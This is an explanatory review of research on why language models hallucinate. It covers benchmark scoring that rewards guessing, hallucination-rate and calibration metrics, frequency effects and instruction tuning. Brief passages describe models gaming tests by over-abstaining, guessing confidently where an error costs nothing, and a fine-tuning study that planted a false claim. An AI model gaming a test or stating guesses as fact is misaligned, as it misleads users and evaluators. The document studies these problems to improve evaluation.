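| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

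With a closed rubric, the check prevented many errors but lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. It cut Gemini 3 Pro's errors by 19 percentage points and its right answers by 10, so it would raise that model's score if the penalty for an error were more than about half the credit for a right answer. A smaller penalty would be enough for the other three models.

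Under open rubrics, the check raised every score, including the one with no penalty. With no penalty, the rubric gave the model no reason to abstain, so it chose the better of its two answers and never said "I don't know". The small gains in that case show that a second attempt helps, not that abstaining can improve accuracy.

The check also helped when Kalai and colleagues subtracted a point for each error without telling the models, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty mainly helped when the check wasn't used. It raised GPT-5's score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18, because the model could decide for itself when to abstain.

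Even so, the models did not adapt enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than always answering "I don't know". With a penalty of 3, a score is negative only if fewer than 75% of the answers given are right, yet under the rubric the models were supposed to answer only if they were more than 75% sure. They were therefore overconfident, although in all but one case they abstained more as the stated threshold rose.

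The experiment shows that a method for reducing hallucination can look like an improvement under one score but not under another. It did not include developers choosing a score. Apart from its score, developers might reject this particular check because it needs three model calls per question instead of one.

### Two models with nearly the same accuracy

A comparison of two small OpenAI models shows how much an accuracy score can leave out. Kalai and colleagues took the first two rows of this table from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5. For the *Nature* paper, they reran SimpleQA on o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, first with the ordinary questions and then with an instruction to make a best guess.

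| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's system card | GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Rerun, ordinary questions | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Rerun, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In the system card, o4-mini gets slightly more questions right than GPT-5-thinking-mini. But only 24% of the answers it gives are correct, compared with 46% for GPT-5-thinking-mini. If each error lost one point, GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini would score −51.

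The rerun explains most of the difference. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and overtook o4-mini in accuracy. It answered about 62 more questions per hundred but got only about six more right. So most of its abstentions had been justified, and its lower accuracy on the ordinary questions came from caution rather than a lack of knowledge.

This is also the most direct evidence that a model's behaviour can depend on how answers are scored, because the model and the questions stayed the same and only the statement about scoring changed. It shows that GPT-5-mini could separate answers it had good reason to trust from guesses, and that a sentence in the prompt was enough to make it give both. A sceptic could call this ordinary instruction following, since the prompt told the model what to do, but the model still had to be able to tell the two kinds of answer apart.

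Claude Opus 4.5 responded in a similar way. With ordinary questions, it left about a third unanswered and got 37% right. With an open rubric and no penalty, its accuracy rose to 46%, so its caution had lowered its score by nine points on the measure that developers often report.

### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

Some newer tests do penalise errors. One of the most prominent is AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, based on academic and industry sources. Models have to answer from memory, without a search engine or other tools.

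The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, and always abstaining earns zero. Artificial Analysis announced the test in *AA-Omniscience* (November 2025) and reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread:

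$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}$$

The hallucination rate leaves right answers out of its denominator, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language news report, reports that GPT-5.5 had the best accuracy on the test, at 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%. Since it failed to answer 43% of questions correctly, about 37% of all its responses were wrong. It still led the company's general ranking of models by three points.

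In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the original test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on the new version, and scores from the two versions aren't comparable. Part of the set is public, which could help models that have trained on it, but across 86 models the average scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points.

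The next table combines the figures in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* at the start of November 2026 with those Artificial Analysis (2026) gave for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a few days earlier. Values marked ≈ follow from the published figures. The last column shows what the same responses would score with a three-point penalty for each error.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Published score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
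|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | ≈4.6% | 11% | 54 | ≈44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | ≈65% | ≈17% | 50% | 48 | ≈14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | ≈22% | ≈69% | 46 | ≈2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | ≈48% | ≈2.1% | 4% | 46 | ≈42 |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a hallucination rate of 50%. Newer models have since come out, including Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026).

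Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon have the same published score, but in every hundred questions Claude Fable 5.1 gets 20 more right and 20 more wrong. It has the highest accuracy of the four models. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, Gemini 4 Argon would lead with about 29 points, and both Claude models would be far below zero. These figures are calculated from answers the models had already given, and models told about a higher penalty might have abstained more.

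The hallucination rate is also flawed, because a model can reduce it to zero by never answering. Artificial Analysis listed the small model MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest rate, 1%, on an older version of the test. Readers need to see accuracy alongside the rate to tell a well-informed model from one that refuses nearly every question.

### A ranking that already penalises guessing

At least one prominent ranking now favours guessing less. Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience in its general Intelligence Index, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for 1 minus the hallucination rate.

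Suppose that a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 25 wrong and abstains on 25. Its hallucination rate is 50%, so the test contributes 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 points to its index. If the model answers one more question and is right, the contribution rises by only about 0.05 points, because the extra right answer also raises the hallucination rate by shrinking its denominator. If it is wrong, the contribution falls by 0.10 points. This model should therefore answer only if it is more than about two thirds sure.

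The threshold varies by model. It is about one third for a model that has answered nothing yet and over 80% for a model with the results of Claude Opus 5.5. The questions don't state the threshold, so the rubric is closed in the terms of Kalai and colleagues. Most of the rest of the index also consists of tests that give no particular credit for abstaining.

Even so, a developer can now rise in this ranking by reducing errors. When Google released Gemini 4 Argon, the model matched GPT-6 Astra on the version of the index then in use. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the gains to fewer hallucinations and better performance on tasks that require the model to act on its own. This doesn't show whether Google reduced hallucinations because of the ranking.

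### How much of the guessing this explains

The proof about accuracy scoring shows what a test-taker should do to get the most points, but not how heavily developers rely on accuracy when they choose a model, or how many hallucinations result. Kalai and colleagues say that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Evaluations have an indirect effect because developers keep the training methods and models that score well.

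A developer could measure how much the choice of score affects hallucination by selecting twice from the same candidate models, once by accuracy and once with a penalty for errors, and comparing how often the two winners hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues report no such comparison. In their experiment, Gemini 3 Pro had an error rate of 28% without the consistency check and 9% with it, but treating that gap as the effect of the score assumes a developer who considers only accuracy.

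Developers evidently consider more than test scores. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it abstained on half of SimpleQA and scored slightly below its predecessor. Anthropic and Google also released models that lost some accuracy by abstaining. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank abstaining above answering wrongly. These cases contradict the paper's claim that language models are "always in exam mode", though o4-mini and GPT-5.5 fit it well.

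A further difficulty for this view is that models scored below zero even when the prompt stated the penalty for wrong answers. If they guessed only because they expected no penalty, stating it should have stopped them, but it just made them more cautious. Perhaps selection and training on accuracy had made answering a habit that a prompt only partly changes. Or the models may have misjudged how likely they were to be right, in which case new scoring rules would not help until their estimates improved. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because it changed the prompts and not the training.

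Open rubrics also differ from ordinary use. Few people who ask a chat model for a date add that a wrong answer loses three points and a right one earns one. A model could learn to be careful when the prompt mentions penalties and to guess otherwise. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that closed rubrics are closer to real requests. They suggest that tests with enough context and suitable hidden penalties could measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error is, although different harms are hard to quantify.

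A model can game a test that rewards abstention by abstaining too often. If "I don't know" earns a credit of 0.9, a program that always gives that answer scores 90%. Kalai and colleagues guard against this by testing each model at several penalties, including zero, where the same program scores nothing. To do well at every setting, a model needs both knowledge and good judgement about when to answer.

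Dividing responses into right, wrong and abstained is also crude. "Probably 1833, but check" is more useful than silence and less misleading than a confident "1833". If the date is wrong, a grader that checks only the date will give both answers the same mark.

### Calibration as a main criterion

Tests can also give credit for doubt by scoring the confidence a model expresses. In September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense called for every benchmark result to include a measure of calibration, in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. They want leaderboards to add a column for it and reviewers to treat leaving it out as a flaw in the method.

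Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration, although OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 had. The two researchers describe their review as an illustration and accept that they may have missed isolated cases.

They argue that most current benchmarks would need little extra work. Measuring calibration requires only a confidence figure for each answer and a record of whether the answer was right. Multiple-choice, short-answer, mathematics and programming tests already mark answers right or wrong, and a tester can ask the model to state its confidence. But stated confidence changes with the wording of the prompt and may differ from the probabilities the model computes, so a report has to specify which one it used. Researchers haven't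 yet agreed on how to define confidence or correctness for open-ended writing.

The choice of measure matters too. In the earlier example of 20 answers, stating the same confidence every time was enough to bring the expected calibration error to zero. The Brier score, an older measure from weather forecasting, doesn't have this problem to the same degree. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $\hat p_i$ and the result $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

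$$\text{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i-y_i)^2$$

Suppose two models both get 60% of their answers right. One always states a confidence of 60%. The other states 90% for half its answers, and 90% of those are right. It states 30% for the rest, and 30% of those are right. Both models have an expected calibration error of zero, but the second has a better (lower) Brier score, 0.15 compared with 0.24. Only the second model's stated confidence helps a user decide which answers to check.

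Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider their proposal compatible with penalties for confident errors. Kalai and colleagues are more sceptical of calibration as a measure of hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but its users would see only false answers, and some would ignore the warning.

Reporting calibration error in a separate column may not change developers' priorities either. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, already reports it alongside accuracy. When Kalai and colleagues reviewed the exam, most models had calibration errors above 70%, but the main measure was accuracy, which gave no credit for "I don't know".

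## Does text frequency still decide which answers are wrong?

If chat models mainly reproduce likely text, their errors should depend on how often people write something, even when a simple rule gives the one right answer. Frequency could cause errors in two ways. A model may not have learned a fact because too few documents contain it, which would happen even to a perfectly honest system. Or it may have everything it needs to answer correctly, but give a wrong answer because that answer is likelier text. Only the second kind of error shows that the model favours likely text over a correct answer.

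### Ciphers with likely and unlikely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for such competition by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tasks in which the probability of the text should make no difference. One task used a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13 (rot-13), "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". The same rule decodes every sentence, whatever its content.

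The likely sentences came from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" To make unlikely ones, McCoy and colleagues replaced some words with less expected ones of the same length and then shuffled the words, which gave "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the unlikely ones. When the right answer was unlikely text, it often produced a wrong answer that was more likely. GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly, so trouble identifying individual letters doesn't explain this.

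The model may have learned the coded forms of common words better because they appear more often in rot-13 on the internet, which might explain some of the gap. But that should also help when the model encodes sentences, and the gap there was smaller, with 21% correct for likely sentences and 11% for unlikely ones. Likely sentences therefore seem to have an extra advantage when the model has to write them.

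McCoy and colleagues also compared common tasks with rare ones that need much the same steps. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy.

| Common task | Accuracy | Rare task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 3 | 76% | Decode a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
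| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |

The first formula in the third row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so worked examples of it are common on the web. People might also find reverse alphabetical order harder, but a shift of 2 is no harder than a shift of 3. Many explanations of ciphers use a shift of 3 because Julius Caesar did. Sorting numbers is a useful check because writers mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4's accuracy was similar for the two, at 82% and 80%.

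Raw counts don't fully predict accuracy. Rot-13 was by far the most common shift in the web corpus that McCoy and colleagues searched, but GPT-4 decoded a shift of 1 more accurately, at 82% compared with about 50% for rot-13. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may have differed from that corpus.

Comparing tasks mostly shows the effect of practice, since a model that has seen few examples of a cipher with a shift of 2 may not have learned to decode it. Comparing sentences gives better evidence that likelihood competes with the right answer, because the cipher stayed the same.

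### How a likely answer beats a correct one

McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why probability matters even when only one answer is possible. For a correct answer $c$, a wrong answer $w$ and an input $x$, the rule gives

$$\frac{P(c\mid x)}{P(w\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid c)}{P(x\mid w)}\times\frac{P(c)}{P(w)}.$$

The first factor on the right measures how strongly the input favours the correct answer. The second compares how likely the two answers are as text, before the model has seen the input. If a model decoded perfectly, $P(x\mid w)$ would be zero and the second factor wouldn't matter, but real models are rarely that certain.

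Suppose that a model's reading of a coded sentence favours the correct answer by 9 to 1. If the correct sentence is 20 times as likely as the wrong one, the odds are 180 to 1 and the model gives it a probability of 99.4%. If it is 20 times less likely, the odds are 0.45 to 1 and its probability is only 31%. The model decodes equally well in both cases. If it could check the letters until the input favoured the correct answer by 1,000 to 1, the unlikely sentence would get 98%. (All of these ratios are invented.)

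McCoy and colleagues claim only that a language model's behaviour should resemble the result of this calculation, not that the model performs it. On their account, likelihood influences the answer more when the model is uncertain, so reducing that uncertainty should also reduce the influence of likelihood. They tested models with simple prompts, but expected that step-by-step reasoning would raise accuracy.

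In 2024, the same group tested OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, and found that reasoning had weakened the effect of likelihood without removing it. Their follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, reports large improvements, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as joining the second letters of words. But o1 still did better when the answer or the task was common, and it needed less reasoning in those cases.

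### Facts that few documents contain

A model can decode a sentence by reasoning because all the information is in the prompt, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. For facts like birthdays, the main question is how many training documents must mention them before a model learns them.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. Accuracy rose strongly with the count. Questions with more of these documents might also be easier for other reasons, so the researchers removed some of the documents from a corpus and trained a model on the rest. Its accuracy on the affected questions fell.

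In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used Wikipedia page views to measure how popular the subject of each question was. Larger models answered more accurately about popular subjects but improved little on the least popular ones. Giving the model a retrieved passage helped most with obscure subjects, as one would expect if the models lacked the facts that the passage supplied.

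The theorem about facts that appear only once makes a more exact prediction, that the rate of false statements should rise with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns tested this on small models by changing how often facts were repeated in artificial training data, and false statements became more common as the share of one-off facts grew. Outsiders can't run the same test on the leading chat models because their developers don't release the training text. Even when a corpus is open, it is so large that it's very hard to count how often a particular fact appears in all its wordings.

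Comparisons between languages are a rough substitute, because the facts stay the same while the amount of text changes. A University College London study for UNESCO in November 2026 asked AI models about climate science. Their average accuracy was 88.6% in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged*. The models generally did better in languages with more online text.

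This is only a correlation, and the drop is modest. Spanish, French and Portuguese did about as well as English despite having far less text online, so accuracy doesn't rise in proportion to the amount of text. The models clearly had access to many of these facts in English, so some of the Swahili errors may come from misreading the question or failing to use knowledge learned in another language.

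### Obscure items and invented ones

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) focuses on specialised subjects that web text covers thinly. Its 950 opening questions are about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and generates two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The model under test has to cite a source for each factual claim, except in the programming conversations.

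An automated judge then picks out individual claims, searches for the cited sources and reads them in full where it can. A claim counts as a hallucination if its source is wrong, doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For programming, the judge marks a whole answer as hallucinated if it contains any invented package, function or argument.

Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it, the lowest rate of any configuration tested. GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode fell from 53.8% to 38.2% with search. Fan and colleagues chose hard subjects and counted a true statement with the wrong citation as a hallucination, so these figures don't mean that three in ten everyday answers are false. On programming, Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with search (29.0%) than without it (25.7%).

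The results for research questions show where the errors lay. A claim can fail on both counts, so the two rates overlap.

| Model | Source wrong or non-existent | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Fan and colleagues hypothesise that frequency explains the difference between the columns, because many web pages repeat a paper's title, while the details of its method may appear only in the paper itself. A simpler possible explanation is that a detailed claim can be wrong in more ways than a title can. The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims, its verdicts on content matched human verdicts 87.9% of the time, while the two human annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

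Likelihood may affect answers more directly as a conversation goes on. In the tasks with citations, models hallucinated more in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer appeared again later. Fan and colleagues think the models build on their own earlier mistakes. Once an invented reference is in the conversation, repeating it becomes a more likely continuation. In programming, the hallucination rate fell in later turns, probably because the questions became narrower.

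A separate experiment used 350 short questions to compare obscure items with invented ones. For art and research, half of the questions were about real but little-known works, such as paintings in local galleries or papers with fewer than 50 citations. The other half used the same wording but asked about works that didn't exist. The models hallucinated more about the real works and abstained more often on the invented ones.

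This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the frequency view. If errors just became more common as text became scarcer, invented works should cause the most, because their titles appear in no documents. Any answer about them is also bound to be wrong, whereas a guess about a real painting might be right. Fan and colleagues propose that a real but obscure work leaves enough traces in the training text to make an answer seem possible, but too few to make it reliable. They connect this with the argument of Kalai and colleagues that guessing is worthwhile whenever there is some chance of being right.

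The models must therefore have had some signal that separated unfamiliar names from faintly familiar ones, and they used it when deciding whether to answer. The signal tracks familiarity rather than whether a particular answer is correct, so it fails on obscure subjects, where the name is familiar but the details are missing. GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more in its thinking mode, especially on these subjects, so the failure can be at least partly corrected.

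### What has changed in newer models

Most of this evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) tested how well such evidence lasts. They repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the size of the effect and compared the trend's value at the end of September 2026 with the original effect size.

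A finding counted as expired if a fifth of the original effect or less remained. Of the findings, 44% had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had become stronger. These categories describe the trend across models, so an expired effect can still be strong in some models.

Two of the expired findings, on counting letters and on arithmetic in unusual number bases, resemble tasks that McCoy and colleagues used. Newer models mostly cope with unusual bases, although a model that depended on familiar examples should struggle with them, because nearly everyone writes sums in base 10. Queen and Zou's results don't show whether the models learned a more general method or were just trained on more examples, since developers may well have trained them on tasks that earlier models were known to fail.

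The finding that language models often fabricate citations is also out of date. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works GPT-3.5 cited were fake. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to recent models and found that several, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, rarely invented a citation, though some others still did. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes the rate for the leading models as at or approaching zero.

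Models still hallucinate in specialised fields and invent names of software packages, but less often than they did. The reversal curse, in which a model can name a famous person's mother but can't name the child when asked about the mother, has also become less common without disappearing. This error is especially relevant to frequency because people write such facts mostly in one direction, and a model that had learned the relationship itself should be able to answer in either direction.

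One of the effects that grew stronger also fits a preference for likely outputs. When asked for random numbers, newer models favour some numbers even more than models did in the original finding. Reasoning about the question can't show that 7 is a better answer than 4, so nothing counteracts this bias. The bias needn't come from pretraining text, though, since post-training can also make a model's outputs less varied.

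Queen and Zou published their work as a web page on 2 November 2026, without peer review. The 50 findings are a selection of well-known results, so the percentages don't apply to research on language models in general. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* relays a report in *Nature* and also quotes Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who cautions that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

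Topaz led an audit of 2.47 million biomedical papers. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, fabricated references rose from about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in the first weeks of 2026. This rise is compatible with Queen and Zou because papers take months to appear, many writers use older or weaker models, and a small error rate can still produce many errors if enough people use the tools.

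In a larger audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) examined 111 million references and estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were hallucinated. The invented references disproportionately credited scholars who were already prominent. Well-known names appear in more reference lists, so a model that filled a gap with likely text would pick them more often. This explanation is an inference, because the audit examined finished papers and not the models' probabilities.

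### Old myths and outdated figures

Researchers first tested whether models repeat common falsehoods by asking them about popular misconceptions, and on one such test, TruthfulQA, larger models once did worse than smaller ones. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks. The questions covered similar material, from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

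The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. However, they sometimes presented old information as current. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the test, gives examples. Some answers from Gemini and Claude put the weekly payment to asylum seekers at £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. On 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

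Frequency could explain the outdated answers. Several years of articles name Starmer as prime minister, and only a few weeks of articles name Burnham. But Full Fact didn't test this explanation. DeepSeek's training may have ended before July, in which case its training data wouldn't include the change of prime minister. A chatbot that searches the web might also have found an old page.

The most suggestive case is a question about when England last won a major football tournament. Several chatbots correctly answered 2025 on some days, counting that year's women's European Championship, and 2022 on others. They could find the right answer but sometimes still gave an older one. But different search results on different days would produce the same pattern.

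At least one of the errors was unrelated to text frequency. On 4 August, Gemini was asked how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026 and answered 12,210. It had correctly subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from a running total of 14,526, but that total also included arrivals on 1 August.

A smaller test, Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* (2026), put 50 questions to 15 assistants in German and English, mostly about facts that had recently changed. On the 44 questions whose answers had changed, about one response in six was wrong, and the errors tended toward the older answer. Only six questions had unchanged answers, so the test gives little evidence of how often assistants report changes that never happened. The test is also unreviewed and comes from a trade site.

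Despite the better results on old myths, chatbots still make major errors about new false claims. In another trial, Full Fact asked several models about false claims just before publishing its own articles on them, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Most of the models it asked said that an AI-generated picture of a broken aircraft window was real. There may be almost no accurate text about a picture that appeared that morning, because writers have had little time to debunk it, unlike an old myth.

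The form of a denial may matter as much as the number of denials. A 2026 study fine-tuned three models on thousands of invented documents, including some in which the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. When the researchers added warnings that the claims were false, the models still accepted them 88.6% of the time on average, according to CDR.cz's *AI si zapamatovala nesmysl lépe než upozornění, že jde o lež*, a Czech report on the study. One of the models, Qwen, accepted the claims 2.5% of the time before the training and 92.4% of the time after training without warnings.

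The warnings failed even though they were at the start of a document or beside the false sentences. Models became much less likely to accept the claims only when the denial was part of the sentence itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win". Articles that debunk old myths often contain many such sentences, which could help explain why chatbots resist those myths. But training a model on thousands of extra documents about one claim, after its main training, pushes it towards that claim much more strongly than web text would normally push it towards a myth.

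The models also used the false claim in further reasoning. When asked who would win a 100-metre race against Sheeran in 2024, they said Sheeran would, easily. So frequent text can change what a model treats as fact, as well as making a false sentence likely. When that happens, the model has no competing true belief for the likely answer to override.

### Telling the two causes apart

Researchers can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether the model hadn't learned the fact or produced likelier text instead. They can find out by holding the model's knowledge fixed and changing only how likely the right answer is as text, as in the cipher experiment. For the payment to asylum seekers, they could switch off web search and ask the model which rate replaced £8.86 in June 2025. If it reliably answers £9.95 but gives £8.86 when asked for the current rate, it has learned the new figure but is still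 more likely to produce the older one. If it can't name the new rate however they ask, it probably hasn't learned it.

The remedy for a wrong answer depends on its cause. If a model lacks a fact, it needs a source that contains it or has to abstain. If it can produce the right answer but doesn't, it may only need to reason for longer or check its first answer, which is how o1 improved on the rare tasks. Web search can help in both cases, but only if the page it finds is current and the model reports it accurately.

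## What does instruction tuning change: knowledge, style or confidence?

A chat model keeps nearly everything its base model learned in pretraining. Instruction tuning uses far less text than pretraining, yet it greatly changes the model's answers. It may teach the model a style, change which facts it can produce, or change how much probability it assigns to an answer. These effects are easy to confuse because a fluent, confident answer can look like a better-informed one.

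Researchers often call released chat models "instruction-tuned", although developers have usually trained them with preference learning too. Comparing such a model with its base version therefore measures the effect of post-training as a whole. To separate the stages, researchers need the intermediate versions, which only a few developers release.

### How far a thousand examples go

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case for style in *LIMA*, short for "less is more for alignment". They tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 requests with carefully chosen answers, without preference learning. On 300 new requests, people judged its answers as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time. Adding 30 conversations to the training data raised the share of excellent replies in longer exchanges from 45% to 76%. The researchers concluded that a model acquires almost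 all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while tuning teaches it which format to use with users, a view they called the superficial alignment hypothesis.

Ratings like these are weak evidence about knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tuned open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on factual questions with known answers, tuning closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT, and more imitation data of this general kind sometimes made the models less accurate. Using a larger base model helped much more. The tuned models had learned ChatGPT's fluent, confident style, and raters without expert knowledge or much time tended to miss the errors.

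Gudibande and colleagues improved accuracy on a test only when they tuned models on ChatGPT's answers to similar questions. Tuning can therefore help with facts in a narrow area, perhaps by teaching the model to produce what it had already learned.

Later work has largely upheld the claim about style but not the claim about abilities. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin et al., 2023) took text written by the chat version of Llama 2 7B and compared each token with the base model's predictions at that position. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 78% of the time and among its top three 92% of the time. Most of the differences were in stylistic words, such as linking phrases and disclaimers. This doesn't show that accuracy stayed the same, because one token in a fifty-token answer may determine whether the answer is correct, for example by naming Sydney instead of Canberra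 as Australia's capital.

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested models on questions with known answers. A handful of tuning examples was enough to set the style, but accuracy in mathematics and on questions that combine several facts kept rising as they added more, roughly as a power law. In 2025 DeepSeek tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning written by its R1 model, and their mathematics improved considerably. These results are compatible with what Gudibande and colleagues found about facts, because a model can learn steps from worked reasoning and apply them to new problems, but it can't do the same with a finished answer about an obscure painter.

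### When tuning introduces new facts

Developers might try to fill gaps in a model's knowledge by putting the missing facts in the example answers. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this on a base version of Google's PaLM 2, using short questions about people, places and works.

They began by measuring what the model already knew. They put each question to it with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For every prompt, they recorded the answer the model gave when it always took the most probable token, and then sampled 16 more. The results sorted the facts into four groups:

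| Group | Most probable answers | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Right with all ten prompts | Not needed |
| Maybe known | Right with some prompts | Not needed |
| Weakly known | Never right | Right at least once |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right |

Gekhman and colleagues then tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the others. When its accuracy on held-out questions peaked, it had learned most of the known examples but only a small share of the unknown ones. With more training it learned those too, and its accuracy on other questions fell. A simple formula described the results well, in percentage points:

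$$\text{accuracy} \approx 37 + 7k - 8u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and $u$ is the same for unknown facts. If half the set is unknown, a model that has learned all the known facts and a tenth of the unknown ones would score about 40%. After learning the rest, it would score about 36.5%. In the most extreme case, a model trained only on unknown facts until it had memorised them answered little more than half of the highly known questions correctly.

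Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the damage. Tuning sets for chat models are more varied than these lists of similar questions, so the formula doesn't predict how much accuracy a chat model would lose. But the experiment shows that tuning on true statements can make a model less accurate.

One possible reason is that such examples teach the model to give answers its memory doesn't support. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. Suppose a tuning set asks for the birthdays of 100 people the base model has never encountered and gives the correct dates. The model can't work out the dates, so the easiest way to lower its loss is to produce a plausible date whenever a name is unfamiliar. If the developer replaces those dates with "I don't know", the easiest way is to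 abstain.

Kang and colleagues found that models' answers to unfamiliar trivia and multiple-choice questions resembled the example answers to unfamiliar questions in the tuning data. Changing those examples changed how the models responded when they lacked knowledge. A contractor who looks up an obscure date and writes it into an example answer may therefore teach the model to invent dates. This depends on the model, since a larger one may already know the date.

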